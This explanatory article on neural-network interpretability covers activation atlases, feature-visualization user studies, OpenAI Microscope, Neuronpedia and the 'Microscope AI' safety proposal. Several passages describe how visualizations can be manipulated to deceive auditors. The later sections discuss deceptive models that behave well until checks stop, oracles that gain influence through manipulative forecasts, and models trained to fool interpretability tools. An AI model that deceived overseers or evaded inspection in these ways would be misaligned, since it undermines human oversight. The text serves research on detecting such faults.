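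The atlas of the middle layer 4c has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and water, which merge into one another. It also has regions for people, lettering and fruit. Comparing layers suggests how the network combines simpler features. For example, sand and water are separate in 4c but appear together in 5b, the last layer before the class scores. In 4d, the cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The window cells support "streetcar" more strongly than "fireboat", so the network seems to need the water to tell the two apart.

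### Patches that people designed from the atlas

People could easily be inventing stories about attractive pictures, so Carter and colleagues tested some of these readings by changing the input. They took two classes that are easily confused and arranged the cells by how much more each supported one class than the other. In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like the red stitching of a baseball. They guessed that the network used the same detector for baseballs and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it became "baseball".

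They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. Choosing the best of the four corners and the best size for each photograph raised the rate to about 1 in 2. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover part of the original object.

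This is a test by intervention, in Hacking's sense. It is good evidence that people can use the atlas to find real weaknesses they had not known about, but weaker evidence that the atlas is accurate in general. Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and they warned that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch and that many of the atlas's images have no effect when pasted in. They did not report how well people could guess effective patches without an atlas. A changed answer also does not prove that the baseball worked through the particular combination of neurons in that cell. Patches that a computer optimizes directly fool a network far more reliably, but they do not come from anyone's understanding of it.

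Carter and colleagues described several limits of the method itself:

- An atlas can show only what occurs in the sample. The photographs must resemble the ones the researcher cares about, and there must be enough of them, although 100,000 vectors often sufficed.
- It does not show how neurons combine. A few hundred neurons can produce an enormous number of combinations, and the atlas shows the ones that occurred without showing their parts.
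- Atlases of different layers do not line up, so similar features appear in unrelated places. For the same reason it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.
- The result depends on settings. UMAP and similar programs can produce different maps of the same data, and a badly chosen grid can hide a feature in an average.

They also tried grouping the vectors with standard clustering methods, which would have guaranteed that each picture represented a real concentration of activations. They rejected these methods partly because the images looked worse. Appearance is a reasonable criterion for designing a display, but it doesn't indicate whether an image is accurate.

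### Whether people can predict a neuron from its pictures

Researchers had used feature visualization for about a decade before anyone measured how much it helped people understand neurons inside a network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments, with 10 and 23 participants, for *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, a choice they would get right half the time by guessing.

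Participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images from the method in *Feature Visualization*, and 92 per cent of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than other people. Units that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

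These numbers are close to a best case, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range. Matching one photograph to another is also easier than matching it to a strange artificial pattern, so the comparison may seem unfair to synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images.

If synthetic images isolate causes, they should help people predict the effect of a change better than other images do. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 online participants. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Those who saw synthetic images were right 68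 per cent of the time, compared with 66 to 67 per cent for those who saw photographs or other kinds of picture and 60 per cent for those who saw no explanatory images. The pictures helped a little, but the synthetic ones had no clear advantage over the others.

Both studies used InceptionV1, which left open whether newer and larger networks were easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters (the numbers set by training), and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs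 were somewhat harder. People did better with photographs than with synthetic images for every network.

Participants scored about 80 per cent with photographs, but this depended on using extreme test images. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder for two of the networks, by taking test images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, scores fell sharply with photographs and came close to chance with synthetic images. So people who can recognize what excites a unit most may still understand little of its ordinary behaviour. However, researchers had developed the visualization method mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each network but could not revisit every choice.

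### Pictures that do not match a network's behaviour

The studies so far show that people learn less from the pictures than they might expect. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a picture could be completely wrong by building a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a doughnut. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the images produced during feature visualization, from the initial noise to the finished picture. The new unit copies the feather unit's activation for photographs and the doughnut unit's activation for all other images, so the optimization follows the doughnut unit's gradient.

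Geirhos and colleagues used the same trick to give units in the last layer a picture of the Mona Lisa. Manipulating the pictures of the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly the same picture without changing that network's accuracy. A company that wanted to hide what its model does could therefore deceive an auditor who relied on these pictures, though they did not know whether this would ever be a realistic threat.

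They also examined an unmanipulated InceptionV1. If the picture for a class such as "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, the pictures scored about 0, so a picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test used class units because researchers know for certain what those are supposed to detect. It did not directly evaluate the pictures of neurons in the middle of the network.

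Geirhos and colleagues then proved a more general result. Even if someone knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, no method can guarantee a better prediction for a new image than the midpoint between the two values. This holds for neural networks in general, because for every unit there is another possible unit with the same two extremes and very different behaviour in between. Guarantees exist only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

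This theorem concerns the worst case. It means that a picture cannot be trusted without further evidence about the unit, but it does not show that trained networks contain such misleading units. People in the experiments did predict better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods such as dataset examples.

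### Newer pictures and a harder test

One recent attempt to improve the pictures, MACO, fixes the amounts of broad and fine detail in the image at those of a typical photograph and optimizes only where that detail goes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the visualization method significantly affected how often people chose correctly in an experiment with 174 participants, which used the same kind of covered photographs as the 2021 study.

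*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximizing the target's activation. It collects real images that represent the target, such as image patches that strongly activate a neuron, and records the activations they produce in several layers. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution, which discourages endless repetition of one strongly activating pattern. The real images can also share irrelevant features, such as grass behind a bird's beak, so the method gives less weight to activations that contribute little to the target neuron.

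The resulting pictures are easier to recognize. A separate image-recognition model named the right class for 67 per cent of VITAL's pictures of classes in a network called ResNet-50, against 13 per cent for MACO and 69 per cent for real photographs. In a test with 42 people and nine neurons from inside the network, participants chose correctly 95 per cent of the time with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the older method from *Feature Visualization*. The test covered few neurons and did not include photographs, which had been the hardest to beat. Because VITAL builds its pictures to resemble real images, it may bring back some of the misleading correlations that feature visualization was meant to remove. Görgün and colleagues found that complex scenes remained difficult and that some classes, such as scorpions in one network, did not appear clearly.

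Researchers have also changed how they measure understanding. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that people can do well at choosing between two photographs without knowing what a unit detects. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the newer ViT-B/32, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the answers. The earlier scores were therefore too high, by different amounts for different networks. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 study, but the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline.

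This shortcut does not fully explain why photographs did better than synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues also tested people with a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and photographs still did better, at 73 per cent compared with about 65 for synthetic images.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought a feature was active, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons. Each participant saw a synthetic picture together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active in those photographs, so the study does not show how much the synthetic picture contributed.

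The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people for six networks. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the networks scored between 71 and 86. The highest score went to a network trained on labelled photographs. All four general-purpose networks, which were trained on much broader data or without labels, scored lower than this network of similar size. Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to interpret, while ImageNet accuracy had no significant relationship with interpretability, but six networks are too few to settle either point. People's confidence was a poor guide to interpretability, since they were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which scored lowest on the clicking task.

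## OpenAI Microscope, the public catalogue of neurons

A visitor to OpenAI Microscope first chose a network, such as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. The site then displayed the network's layers. Selecting a layer, such as conv5_1, brought up a picture for each of its units, and selecting a unit brought up more pictures of what excites it, including photographs from the training data. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) walks through these steps, but describes the photographs as relevant to a feature's formation. They show only what excites the trained unit, and a photograph can excite a unit without having influenced its training much.

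Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* quotes the site's explanation of its name. A visitor chose a location in a model, where the microscope points, and a technique, which is the lens. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) lists four techniques: the feature visualization, dataset examples and synthetic tuning curves described in the previous section, and DeepDream, a 2015 technique that applies similar optimization to a whole layer.

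Most of these lenses worked at only one scale. Feature visualization, for instance, applied to a unit but not to the layer containing it.

Microscope used existing techniques. Its pictures came from Lucid, an open-source program that OpenAI helped maintain, and programmers could already make such pictures with a few lines of code. The 2017 appendix to *Feature Visualization* had also let readers browse every unit in layers 3a to 5b of InceptionV1. Microscope extended this to several networks and gave every neuron its own web address.

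### Eight or nine "model organisms"

OpenAI's announcement of Microscope first gives the number of vision models as eight, then further down as nine. Synced and InfoQ repeated the first figure, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* has the second. Nine is better supported, because OpenAI also used it on the Microscope site, in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020). The Next Web itself counted eight. Its article also mentions an "AlexNet (Places)", apparently a second AlexNet trained on photographs of places. The counts may differ because some include AlexNet once and others twice, but this is only a guess.

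VentureBeat names AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2 among the first models. Olah and colleagues also linked examples from a network called VGG19 to Microscope.

The comparison with biologists' model organisms, such as fruit flies and mice, implies that findings accumulate when many researchers study the same few networks. AI safety researchers have since used "model organism" differently, to mean a model they deliberately train to have a fault, such as deceptiveness, so they can study that fault.

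Studying fruit flies helps people understand other animals because they share much of their biology. Studying the networks in Microscope would help people understand other networks only if those networks contain similar features, which is the universality claim from *Zoom In*. A visitor could compare curve detectors from several networks side by side, but similar pictures don't prove that two features are the same. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a fur detector and a dog body detector, whose activations could rise and fall together although they detect different things.

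Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter were the site's main contributors. Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah also contributed. All six co-wrote *Zoom In*, published the month before.

### Why OpenAI built it

The first of OpenAI's three reasons for building the site was speed. Although the models and software were already public, making pictures of neurons was tedious, and Microscope cut the time it took to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. OpenAI said this quick feedback had been essential to discovering unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors.

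The second reason was that a link to a neuron lets other people immediately examine a claim about it. The link also shows exactly which neuron is meant. Five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation, so "unit 447 of layer 4c" could be ambiguous, especially between researchers at different institutions.

The third reason was access. Interpretability research needs little computing power compared with many other areas of machine learning, but making pictures of whole networks can still take hundreds of hours on a GPU, the chip that usually runs them. OpenAI did this once and let everyone reuse the results, under a Creative Commons licence according to VentureBeat. The work was harder than OpenAI had expected because the models had hundreds of thousands of neurons in total and each model had its own peculiarities.

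### Checking the claim about the car detector

OpenAI illustrated the second reason with the car detector 4c:447, said to be built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). A sceptical reader could open all three units on Microscope. If the pictures and photographs showed cars, wheels and windows, the labels would be plausible. The reader could also look for images that didn't fit a label, such as the car fronts that excite unit 4e:55 along with cats.

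"Built from", however, is a claim about connections, and none of the site's four techniques shows the weights. For the car circuit in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues linked to a separate weight explorer instead of Microscope. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes a display of this kind. Clicking on a neuron shows its weights to the 50 neurons it is most connected to in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. Readers can therefore check whether the connections in a paper were cherry-picked. The car circuit in *Zoom In* also includes a third unit from layer 4b, number 491, which OpenAI's short example omits.

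An invented detector shows why the weights matter. In the simplified formula used earlier, wheels at 3 and windows at 2 gave the car detector an activation of 1.3. Suppose another detector ignores both and depends on some third feature that occurs only in cars:

car = max(0, 1.15 × third feature − 1)

If the third feature is at 2 in the same photograph, this detector also outputs 1.3. Its strongest dataset examples would also be cars, and the wheel and window detectors in the layer before would look the same. The optimized image might help distinguish the two detectors, since this one's would be less likely to include wheels. But even an image full of wheels would not prove that the signal had passed through unit 4b:373.

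The weights of the real detector support OpenAI's claim. To find out how much the wheel detector matters for a particular photograph, a researcher also needs its activation at each position in that photograph. The most direct test is to set the wheel weight to zero, as described earlier. Microscope held results that OpenAI had computed in advance, so visitors had to download the model and run it themselves to do this test.

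The site also could not show what happens to the car signal afterwards. *Zoom In* links to three of the dog detectors in layer 4d that share the car feature (units 241, 277 and 417). Their Microscope pages could show that cars excite them, but not whether the network uses that response to identify a car. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) calls research into what activates a neuron "input-centered" and research into its effects "output-centered". Microscope was input-centred and showed one unit at a time.

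### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study connected with Microscope. It examined CLIP, an OpenAI vision system that had learned to match images with text. Its main finding was that some neurons respond to an idea whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. One neuron responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic book character Spider-Man, in costume or as an illustration.

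The researchers compared it with a human neuron that neuroscientists had reported in 2005. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, that neuron responded to the actress Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, to drawings of her and to her written name, but not to other famous actors.

Petrov and Goh first noticed the Spider-Man neuron by looking at dataset examples rather than optimized images. The team used both methods to study neurons in RN50x4, a version of CLIP, and found most of them easy to interpret. Some responded to particular emotions, geographic regions or art styles, and some seemed to count. OpenAI regarded these neurons as extreme cases of neurons that respond to several distinct things. The things each neuron responds to usually share a theme, unlike the cats and cars that activate unit 4e:55.

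The researchers did more than describe what excites the neurons. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks and to the text "$$$", and they could use this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten words in a photograph also often caused misclassifications. These results show that CLIP's responses to text can change its answers, which a catalogue page could not have established. They are weaker evidence about neuron 1330 in particular, because text in an image also affects other neurons.

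Some neurons also showed harmful associations. One that responded to the Middle East was also associated with terrorism, and another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI hoped that interpretability tools would help people find such problems before using a model. A catalogue is a reasonable tool for this, since visitors can come across associations that nobody had thought to test for.

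But a catalogue of neurons can miss information that a model has learned. CLIP could often recognize San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, in the researchers' own photographs. But the researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and could not break the concept down neatly into units such as "California" and "city". They thought the information was probably stored as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

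Cammarata found another limitation while labelling more than 1,500 images for the study. Some neurons behaved in distinctly different ways at medium and strong activations, so the images that activated them most strongly did not represent the rest. This may partly explain why people in the experiments described earlier had such difficulty predicting a neuron's ordinary behaviour from extreme examples.

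### What became of the site

OpenAI had planned to add more models and techniques within months of the release. In March 2021, with the CLIP study, it added pages for every neuron in RN50x4. The pages included optimized images, dataset examples and results from a new technique called text feature visualization. Petrov and Goh also had to move Microscope to a different backend (the software behind the site), which Goh and colleagues describe as a difficult technical challenge.

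It is unclear whether OpenAI made any substantial additions after that, or whether the site still works in 2026. This matters because OpenAI saw the project's main value in "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over many years. Old papers lose part of their evidence if their links to neurons stop working. Researchers can regenerate the pictures with Lucid, but its 2020 version depends on an old release of TensorFlow.

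Someone has since built an independent microscope for InceptionV1. Each neuron's page, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, shows an optimized image and the ten ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most, each with a close-up of the region responsible. The microscope's creator cautions that the images are evidence and "not definitive semantic labels".

### Catalogues of language model neurons

Catalogues for language models rely mainly on dataset examples, shown as passages with the words that activate a neuron highlighted. Optimization is harder with text than with images because a program can adjust a pixel's colour slightly but can't turn one word gradually into another. Neel Nanda's Neuroscope, from 2022, showed such passages for every neuron in a range of models, but Gerstner and Schütze note that it has not kept up with newer models.

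Language models have far too many neurons for people to read all these passages. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. The idea came from Cammarata, who had also worked on Microscope and the CLIP study. To score an explanation, the researchers had a language model use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text, then compared the predictions with the real values. A high score means that the explanation predicts when the neuron is active, but it gives little information about how the neuron affects the model's next word. OpenAI then grouped similar explanations and asked GPT-4 to name each group, according to its account quoted in Willison's blog post of the same title.

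Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, used OpenAI's data and code to create Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. It began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small and also drew on Neuroscope. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that an early version was a role-playing game whose players wrote explanations for neurons. They submitted more than 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers.

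Gerstner and Schütze's own catalogue, GLUScope, shows how lists of the strongest activations can mislead. In many recent language models, each neuron calculates two numbers from its input, called "gate" and "in", and combines them:

activation = Swish(gate) × in

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. If gate is 3 and in is 2, Swish(3) is about 2.86 and the activation is about 5.7. If gate is −1 and in is −2, Swish(−1) is about −0.27 and the activation is about 0.5. The second activation is also positive, because it is the product of two negative numbers, but it would rarely appear in a list of the highest values.

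One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B raises the probability of the word "again" when its activation is positive. Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text and recorded the strongest examples separately for each combination of signs of the two numbers that determine the activation. They saw no obvious pattern when both numbers were positive. Both were negative 17 per cent of the time, and the strongest of those examples were closely related to "again", such as the word "once" where "once again" would make sense. A conventional catalogue of the highest and lowest activations would not have shown this pattern.

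GLUScope covers only a few neurons, on the grounds that nobody can look at every neuron in a model. Users can add pages for other neurons.

### From neurons to learned features

Neuronpedia instead began to catalogue features learned by sparse autoencoders, which often separate meanings that are mixed together in a neuron. *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* describes a search for "red" that found a learned direction that responded clearly to the colour and somewhat less to the sentence "My favorite color is crimson". It calls the neurons returned by the same search "frankly, terrible". This single favourable example doesn't show how often learned features are better than neurons.

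In March 2025, Neuronpedia held data on 11 models, with more than 60 million features and related items, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. By October 2026, it listed 40 models, including several versions of some, and more than five terabytes of data. Users could search 50 million features and other directions. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small to recent open-weight systems from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but did not include the leading closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

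A catalogue can identify a neuron by its model, layer and number, because the neuron is part of the network. An entry for a learned feature must also specify the autoencoder, since another autoencoder trained on the same layer may divide the activations differently. Neuronpedia has several sets of features for GPT-2 Small alone. Two researchers who disagree about a feature may therefore be disagreeing about the autoencoder rather than the model.

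Whoever trains the autoencoder also chooses the number of features, which can run to millions, so language models have to write most of the labels. *Announcing Neuronpedia* called its early automatic explanations "not currently amazing". Gerstner and Schütze cite four studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did not always outperform simpler methods, and defend continued work on individual neurons partly for this reason.

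Neuronpedia overcomes some of the limits of OpenAI Microscope. A feature's page shows how often the feature is active, which output words it makes more likely, and which text activates it most. Users can enter their own text to see whether the feature responds. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature and watch how the model's answer changes, which is an intervention of the kind Hacking described. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presented a display for a small OpenAI model with very few connections. It shows the connections into and out of each neuron, so a user can check a claim like the one about the car detector without opening a separate weight explorer.

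Even these pages mostly describe a feature's behaviour across many texts. A feature that usually favours a word may contribute nothing to it in a particular sentence, because other features can cancel its effect or produce the same result without it. For questions about one sentence, Neuronpedia has a separate tool that draws attribution graphs from a user's prompt.

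## Microscope AI, the proposal to read a model instead of running an agent

OpenAI Microscope and Neuronpedia are for people who want to understand models. Microscope AI would use similar tools to understand the world.

Hubinger introduced the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post he presented entirely as his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Olah largely agreed with it.

The proposal responded to the common assumption that advanced AI would consist of agents, systems that observe their surroundings and take actions to achieve goals. AI safety researchers worry that a capable agent might pursue goals its developers never intended. Olah thought these researchers had accepted too easily that somebody must build agents. But when Hubinger listed four ways Olah thought interpretability could make AI safer, in order of importance, microscope AI came last. The first three were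 checking a model for problems before release, designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and giving a model feedback during training on how it reaches its answers.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, later set out microscope AI as two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't performing any optimization.
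2. Use the tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

Optimization here means searching options for the one that best achieves some goal. The 2019 post did not include this check. It also allowed an automated process, as well as a person, to act on what the tools revealed.

### Agents, oracles and microscopes

Hubinger distinguished microscope AI from tool AI and from oracle AI, which answers questions. People build tools and oracles to output useful information, so by this distinction Google Translate, as people ordinarily use it, is a tool or an oracle.

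Suppose researchers train a model on the records of millions of patients. If they let it order tests and change prescriptions to keep patients healthy, they are using it as an agent. If a doctor asks it which of two drugs will help a patient and follows the answer, the doctor is using it as an oracle. To use it as a microscope, the researchers would study its features and circuits instead of its answers. They might find that it predicts a disease by combining two blood measurements that doctors had thought unrelated, and then run a clinical trial to test whether the connection is real.

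People can still run the model while they study it, and they have to put some inputs through it to record activations, as Carter and colleagues did for the activation atlas. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) accordingly defines microscope AI so that people may run the model, but only halfway through, and it never produces an output.

### Why unused outputs might be safer

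A system can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Suppose developers publish an oracle's forecasts and then train it to reduce its errors. A bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and a low forecast leaves that chance unchanged. A forecast of 99 per cent would start a panic that makes failure 99 per cent likely. The developers measure the error of each forecast like this:

error = (outcome − forecast)²

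The outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. With these invented numbers, the low forecast has an average error of 0.09 and the high one about 0.01. Both forecasts turn out to be correct probabilities, but training favours the one that ruins the bank, because the result of a panic is easier to predict.

Microscope AI avoids this in two ways. Developers train the model on existing records, so its predictions cannot change the data used to check them. After training, nobody acts on its predictions. The model never scores better by changing what people do, so training does not select for influence over them. People do act on the features they read inside the model, but those features are there because they helped predict the data, not because of their effect on a reader.

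A commenter called Gurkenglas made a similar point under Hubinger's post, arguing that developers have to give an oracle some incentive to produce useful answers, but microscopes "cannot help but understand". Olah called this description eloquent and said it matched his own reasons. Gurkenglas added that a microscope could be useful even if the model had bad goals, since an accurate picture of the world helps with almost any goal.

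The argument rules out one cause of manipulation, but not the possibility that a model trained on fixed data has goals of its own. It also stops applying if developers train many models and keep the ones whose internals look most useful, because they are then selecting for the effect on a reader. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* quotes an earlier essay in which Olah and his co-authors warned of a similar danger, that developers who train a model to look right in an interpretability interface may get one that fools them.

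### The dispute over training and use

Commenters disagreed about what makes microscope AI safe. One asked whether the proposal assumed that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for the results of its actions, is more dangerous than learning to predict data. Olah said yes, and that agents trained this way raise a much wider range of concerns about accidents. Others replied that a model is a microscope because of how people use it after training, so people could train a system by reinforcement learning, disconnect it from anything it could control and then inspect it.

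Another commenter challenged the idea that only oracles need incentives. The commenter argued that developers have to train a microscope too, and that a model that learns to predict text in effect has an incentive to answer "what is the next word?" The commenter concluded that people should use only safe training procedures, whatever they plan to do with the model afterwards.

Steven Byrnes argued that the important safety feature is instead that the AI does not model the consequences of its own outputs, which rules out manipulation and deceit. No agent can meet this condition, since a robot cannot vacuum a floor without predicting what its motors will do. An oracle could meet it, although some people imagine oracles that choose each answer for its effect on the user's beliefs. Byrnes therefore saw two open problems: how researchers can safely train a model that understands the world, and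 how they can build a separate method for extracting its knowledge. He thought interpretability was as good an answer as any to the second problem, and hoped it would extract causes and other relationships as well as features.

The two sides of the dispute describe protections against different things. Training on fixed data prevents selection for influence during training, and leaving the outputs unused limits what the model can do afterwards. A game-playing system that researchers train by reinforcement learning and later inspect has only the second protection. Byrnes's condition is harder to check than either, because a model trained on a large amount of human text will learn how people react to what they read. Whether it applies this knowledge to its own outputs depends on its internals, and can't be determined from the training method alone.

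### Hubinger's four ratings

In his 2020 comparison, Hubinger rated each proposal on two kinds of safety and two kinds of competitiveness. He included competitiveness because doing nothing is also safe, but it would not address the dangerous systems other people would build.

**Outer alignment** is about the training objective: would people like a model that achieved it perfectly? For microscope AI the objective is prediction, and Hubinger thought the answer was probably no. His reason was an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about an idealized predictor called the universal prior. This predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones:

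weight = 2^(−length in bits)

A program of 100 bits therefore gets 1,024 times as much weight as one of 110 bits. Some fairly short programs might describe universes in which intelligent beings develop. Christiano worried that such beings could work out that someone was relying on this kind of predictor, predict accurately for a long time to gain weight, and then give a false prediction at a moment that mattered to them. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, and Hubinger thought practical approximations might avoid the problem completely. He also pointed out that interpretability tools might detect and prevent this kind of optimization.

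**Inner alignment** concerns whether training produces a model with the intended goal. A model can perform well in training while pursuing a different goal. A deceptive model would do this deliberately, behaving well only until its developers stopped checking. Most of Hubinger's 11 proposals try to give the model the right goal or limit the goals it can have. With microscope AI, developers instead look for any sign of optimization and stop training if they find it, which avoids many of the hardest problems.

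It also creates two new problems. The first is that prediction and optimization may be impossible to separate, even in theory. To predict a chess champion's next move, a model may have to search for good moves itself. More generally, a model that can answer "what is the best action for this person?" probably runs some sort of optimization. Developers would have to exclude such questions or find a safe way to handle them, and many decisions people want help with involve predicting what other people will do. The second, practical problem is that the check comes too late if the model begins optimizing and becomes deceptive before the tools can detect it.

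**Training competitiveness** is whether a leading developer could use the training method without losing its lead. Hubinger thought training powerful predictors would probably be competitive, given the success of the language model GPT-2. He was much less sure how much work it would take to extract what they had learned. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) renames this criterion "implementation competitiveness", which suits microscope AI better because most of the difficulty comes after training.

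Better interpretability tools would help with all the problems described so far, but they would do less for **performance competitiveness**, meaning whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger called this perhaps the biggest question mark. A microscope cannot control a robot's fingers, and it doesn't help with small decisions that are too numerous to pay a person to make. It seems better suited to a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or the director of a research programme. A human decision-maker adds little to the cost of these, and customers might pay more to deal with a human. People might also use what they learn from a microscope to build other systems safely.

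### Competition from agents

In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", Gwern argues that agents have two advantages over systems that only inform people. They can act without waiting for a slow human at every step, and they can become more intelligent by choosing for themselves what to observe, calculate and try next. Olah mostly accepted this argument and agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete by default, but he replied that no universal law forces people to build agents. They are the default because many people expect them to be the shortest route to advanced AI.

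He saw two situations in which people might take another route. In the first, machine learning researchers come to value understanding models over raising scores on standard tests. Olah had founded a journal, Distill, partly to give credit for such work, and he hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists. In the second, the leading group of AI developers has very good interpretability tools and a long lead, so it could use microscopes for some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to make agents safe.

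The industry has instead moved toward agents, which are now widely used. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described companies as competing fiercely and increasingly focused on agents, with governments adding to the pressure for military reasons. The shift toward agents does not make a microscope less safe, but it weakens the original case for one, that people could use microscopes instead of agents.

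### Olah's curve of interpretability

Microscope AI also depends on people being able to understand the concepts inside a powerful model. Olah drew a curve to show how he expected this to change as models became stronger. It has four parts:

- Very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, for example, each number shows how much one quantity contributes to the prediction.
- Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled ones.
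- Interpretability then rises again as models gain the capacity for clearer concepts. His example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet.
- Around human level, interpretability begins to fall. The concepts are still clear-cut but become increasingly alien to people.

The curve is only a hypothesis. The experiments described earlier give little support for a steady rise in its third part, since Zimmermann and colleagues found no network easier to interpret than InceptionV1. But most of these experiments measured single neurons, so clearer concepts could still exist as directions across many neurons.

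The last part of the curve matters most for a microscope, because people learn less from a model whose concepts they already have. A commenter asked where Olah would place AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Olah could only speculate, but he thought it must have concepts that human players lack. He expected the concepts in the falling part of the curve to be extremely useful to anyone who learns them, but to take more and more effort to learn.

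Hubinger was more optimistic. He thought the decline appeared only because Olah imagined an unaided person examining the model. With what he called an amplified overseer, a person working with the help of AI systems, interpretability might level off or keep rising. But that person would rely on the assisting systems' outputs, and the reason for using a microscope was to avoid relying on outputs.

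### Whether reading a model can reveal anything new

The most direct criticism of the proposal comes from Charbel-Raphaël, who considered three places where a new piece of knowledge might come from:

- Someone has already written it down. People then need a good search engine, not a microscope.
- Nobody has written it down, and finding it requires experiments or active thought. The system then has to be an agent, so it is no longer a microscope.
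- It is a deep pattern in existing data that a model can learn through prediction alone. People still have to extract it, and a model able to learn such things without exploring may be so capable that it is dangerous.

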